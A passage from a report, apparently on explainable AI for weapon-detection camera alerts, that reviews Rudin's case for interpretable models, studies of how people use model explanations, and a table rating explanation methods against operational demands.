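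DAIS researchers also planned two trials, which Braines and colleagues described in 2020. One was a large online exercise with simple tasks, in which software would record what people did. The other was a smaller exercise with specialists such as intelligence analysts, who would answer a survey afterwards. The researchers had not yet chosen the measures. The survey would have been the weaker part, because people gave low ratings to the designs that protected them best.

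None of these experiments tested an explanation on officers responding to a weapon alert. A trial that did so would also have to reproduce how alerts arrive. At Kenwood, the principal overlooked a cancellation while she enlarged a video on her phone. A laboratory screen that showed everything side by side would not have revealed that problem.

### The case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks researchers are solving the wrong problem when they try to explain black-box models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argued that a post-hoc explanation can't match the original model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. If explanations are right 90% of the time, an officer who receives an alert can't know whether its explanation is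 among the 10% that are wrong.

Rudin also argued that choosing a model people can understand does not usually require giving up accuracy. Her best evidence comes from tabular data with meaningful variables, such as age, sex and criminal record. A few rules using those three predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that American courts have used.

For images, she pointed to a network that Chaofan Chen, Rudin and colleagues published in 2019. It compares parts of a new picture with typical parts from its training pictures and adds up the similarities. For example, it might label a bird by matching its head and wing with those of known species. Its accuracy was close to that of ordinary networks. A rifle detector of this kind could show the analyst a training picture of a barrel and the part of the new picture that it matched. This comparison is part of the calculation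 that produces the label, unlike a saliency map computed afterwards.

One objection is that people can see the comparison without understanding it. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that invisible noise or ordinary image compression could change which parts such a network treated as similar. Security cameras compress their video, so this could happen without an attacker. Vadillo and colleagues cite attacks that change such networks' explanations without changing their labels. The network was also one of the four methods tested in *HIVE*, where people had trouble using its explanations to spot wrong labels.

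People may miss a model's errors even when they can fully follow how it works. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with 3,800 people who estimated the prices of flats with the help of a model. Those who saw a simple formula could predict the model's output better, but they were worse at noticing its large mistakes than people who saw only the output, apparently because the extra detail distracted them.

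On images from London's traffic cameras, the speed rule was easy to check by hand but scored well below the opaque classifier. However, the classifier's test was probably too easy, and the rule relied on a poor car detector.

Rudin's argument is strongest where an interpretable model performs as well as an opaque one on the same local pictures. The buyer then has little reason to choose the opaque model, particularly for detecting weapons. If the interpretable model misses more guns or raises more false alarms, the buyer has to weigh those errors against the benefit of being able to follow its reasoning. The experiments with people give little reason to assume that benefit is large.

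### Which methods meet which demands

The marks below are judgements based on the evidence so far. "In time" means before a guard has to act, and "safe to share" means an ally could receive the explanation without learning much about the camera, the training pictures or the model. The marks in the record column apply only if the owner saves each explanation with its alert.

Written explanations are rated "unmet" for faithfulness because nothing ensures that the sentence describes what caused the label. Rules are rated "partly" because the officer can check the rule but not the networks that supply its detections. Calibrated scores give no reasons. They are the only method here designed mainly to express uncertainty, but they do so reliably only in familiar conditions.

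| Family of methods | Faithful | In time | Stable | Shows uncertainty | Leaves a record | Safe to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering parts of the picture, LIME, Shapley values | Partly | Partly | Partly | Unmet | Met | Partly |
| Gradients, Grad-CAM, layer-wise relevance | Partly | Met | Partly | Unmet | Met | Partly |
| Similar training pictures | Partly | Met | Partly | Unmet | Met | Unmet |
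| Concepts and counterfactuals | Partly | Unmet | Partly | Unmet | Partly | Partly |
| Networks that compare picture parts | Partly | Met | Unmet | Unmet | Met | Unmet |
| Rules that combine detections | Partly | Met | Partly | Partly | Met | Partly |
| Written explanations from vision-language models | Unmet | Partly | Unmet | Partly | Met | Partly |
| Calibrated scores and sets of possible labels | Unmet | Met | Partly | Partly | Met | Met |
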